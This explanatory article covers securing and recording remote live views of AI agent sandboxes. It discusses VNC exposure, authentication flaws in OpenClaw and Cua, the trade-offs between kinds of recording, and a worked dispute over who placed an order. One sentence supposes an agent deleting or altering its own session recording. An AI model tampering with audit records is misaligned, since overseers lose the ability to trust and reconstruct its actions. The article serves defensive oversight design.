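The security company Forescout counted more than 1.6 million VNC servers open to the internet in early 2026, though some were honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to study attackers). Almost 60,000 of the servers had authentication turned off, and more than 670 of those gave direct access to the control panels of industrial equipment. A botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had left its advertisement on the screens of roughly 16,000 servers by 21 February and almost 40,000 by 20 March.

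Earlier surveys found fewer. Rapid7 counted 347,940 VNC servers in 2020, and the security firm Cyble found more than 8,000 without a password, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of VNC instances found exposed without password protection* (2022). The methods differed, so the figures don't show how fast the problem has grown. The nonprofit Shadowserver regularly scans for reachable servers, and since May 2025 its *Accessible VNC Report* has marked those with no authentication.

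In August 2026, the Dutch national cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) warned of a flaw in macOS Screen Sharing, Apple's version of VNC, that let attackers in without valid credentials, however strong the password. NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheid verholpen in macOS Screen Sharing door Apple* (2026) reports attacks on several Macs whose port 5900 was reachable from the internet. In every case, the attacker gained full control and installed a cryptocurrency miner. Apple had already released a fix, but owners have little time to install such fixes. Constantin (2026), in *The macOS Screen Sharing flaw took an AI four hours to crack*, reports that a security firm used an AI agent to build, in four hours, working attacks on this flaw and one other.

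#### Agent sandboxes

Developers of agent software have made similar mistakes. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, can run a browser in a sandbox with a noVNC "observer" view. OSV's *GHSA-25gx-x37c-7pph* (2026), a March entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that this view started without VNC authentication. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw missing VNC authentication in sandbox browser noVNC observer* notes that an intruder could interact with the browser as well as watch it. By default, only programs on the computer running the sandbox could reach the view. The developers gave each sandbox its own password and replaced shared passwords with short-lived links.

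A second flaw followed in April. According to OSV's *GHSA-92jp-89mq-4374* (2026), a web route that helped people open the noVNC view didn't require the intended login. The flaw first appeared in the release that fixed the earlier one, so the repair may well have introduced it. The OSV entry rates its severity 6.9 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.21 < 2026.4.10* rates it 9.2, or critical.

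Protecting the live view also achieves little if the harness's own connection is unprotected. OSV's *CVE-2026-86121* (2026) describes a flaw in Cua, another system for running agents on desktops. In some set-ups, Cua's control server skipped authentication and by default accepted connections from other machines. An intruder could run commands and read files without opening the live view, and a supervisor watching the desktop might see nothing unusual.

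There seems to be no public count of exposed live views in agent sandboxes. The nearest figure comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which found 21,639 OpenClaw control panels on the public internet on 31 January 2026. Owners use these panels, which are separate from the VNC views, to operate the assistant, and some may have required a login. OpenClaw's documentation recommended an SSH tunnel, but thousands of owners had evidently not used one.

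### What to record

Even a well-protected live view leaves no evidence unless it is recorded. The table compares four kinds of recording for a task of 15 minutes, 194 actions and 53 batches, the averages for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0.

| Recording | What it can prove | Storage per task | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved VNC traffic | Which updates a viewer received and what input it sent | Up to 167 MB before compression | Everything on the screen, and every key typed in the viewer |
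| Video | What appeared on the screen, and in what order | 113 MB | Everything on the screen |
| A screenshot after each action | What the screen looked like after each action | 39 MB | Everything on the screen at those moments |
| Action log | What the harness was asked to do, and when | 39 kB | Text the agent typed, file names and commands |

The sizes are rough estimates. The VNC figure assumes each batch redraws a full-colour 1024 by 768 pixel screen once, which takes 3.1 MB. The other figures assume video at one megabit per second, 200 kB per screenshot and 200 bytes per log line. A company running 100 such tasks a day would accumulate about 4.1 terabytes of video a year, but only 1.4 gigabytes of logs. rtrvr.ai lists recording "without insane storage" among its unsolved problems.

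For many agents, saved VNC traffic is the least complete of the four because it can lack screens that appear only briefly and the agent's own input. It is best at showing what a person did during a takeover, but that also makes it dangerous to keep. If someone types a password, the traffic contains the characters, whereas a video usually shows a row of dots.

Screenshots are most useful for explaining an agent's mistake, provided the harness saves the same images it sent to the model. If an agent chose the wrong hotel room, the saved image shows whether the right one was visible. An action log can't show this, and a line such as "left click at (1410, 822)" means little without a picture. The survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a command or a call to a programming interface is often easier to audit than a click but can do more damage in a single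 step.

None of these four recordings shows what a website received. Recordings from Amazon's agent browser also include network traffic (AWS, *Session management*), and a replay displays each request, the website's response and the time (AWS, *Live view and session replay (console)*). This could prove that the browser submitted an order and that the shop accepted it. Network traffic can also contain passwords, card numbers and the codes that keep a user signed in, so the recording needs at least as much protection as the live view.

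An agent with a command line could delete or change a recording stored on its own machine, perhaps while tidying up files. AWS sends recordings to separate storage that the customer chooses. Forescout, which sells a remote-access product of this kind, recommends tying each session to a verified identity and signing the recording cryptographically so that later changes can be detected.

Recording usually has to stop while a person enters a password, which leaves a gap just when someone other than the agent has control. The system can still log who is connected and when they took over.

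### A disputed order

Suppose that a hotel's agent has to put one office chair in a supplier's online basket and stop there. The supplier's website asks for a login, so the supervisor takes over, signs in and returns control. The next day, the hotel receives an invoice for 12 chairs. The supervisor denies ordering them. The logs contain the following:

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09:15 | VNC server | Second viewer connects from an unfamiliar address |
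| 10:12:00 | Harness | Supervisor takes over; screenshots stop |
| 10:13:20 | Supplier | Order placed for 12 chairs |
| 10:13:40 | Harness | Supervisor returns control; screenshots resume |
| 10:13:46 | Harness | Agent clicks at (1410, 822) |
| 10:14:02 | VNC server | Second viewer disconnects |

The agent did not place the order, because the screenshot from 10:13:40 already shows "Thank you for your order" and the agent did not click until 10:13:46. That click only closed the message. The supplier's timestamp of 10:13:20 is not enough to clear the agent. The harness was holding the agent back at that time, but if the supplier's clock was 26 seconds slow, the order arrived at the moment of the agent's click.

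The agent also did not place the order during the takeover through a script it had started earlier. The harness's log lists every command, and none of them started such a script. The remaining possibilities are the supervisor and the second viewer.

The supplier can't tell which of them acted, because both used the same browser, login and internet address. RFB's pointer messages don't identify their sender either. Jones and colleagues similarly report that systems receiving actions from agents and users can't reliably distinguish between the two, which leaves investigators without a usable trail. They list the lack of any record of where input came from among the basic flaws of computer-use agents.

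A source label on each input would settle this case. The VNC server knows which connection each message arrived on, so it could write a line such as "10:13:19, left button, second viewer". The harness would need to label the agent's clicks the same way. The server or harness has to add the label itself, because a sender could lie about its identity. These labels don't reveal what anyone typed, so the system can keep recording them during a takeover. But they identify a connection rather than a person, so if the supervisor and a colleague had opened the same link, the hotel would also need a separate login for each.

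Whoever controls the agent's browser, whether the supervisor or an intruder, acts through the account signed in there, so giving the agent and the supervisor separate accounts with the supplier wouldn't settle who ordered the chairs. Separate accounts would help if the supervisor might have ordered them from another computer. They could also prevent the dispute if the agent's account could fill a basket but only the supervisor's account, on a different device, could pay.

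The AI Agent Index's entry on OpenAI's former ChatGPT agent reports that the agent signed every request it sent to a website, using a published standard. A website could check the signature to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's system. It couldn't rely on the browser name in the request, which could look like ordinary Chrome. If a thief had stolen the hotel's password and ordered the chairs from home, the missing signature would have shown that the order didn't come from the agent.

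In this case, however, the order came from the agent's own browser, and a system that signs every request would presumably sign it no matter who was clicking. The signature would show whether the supervisor or the agent placed the order only if it also covered a statement of who had control at the time. Telling the supervisor from the second viewer would still require the label on the click.
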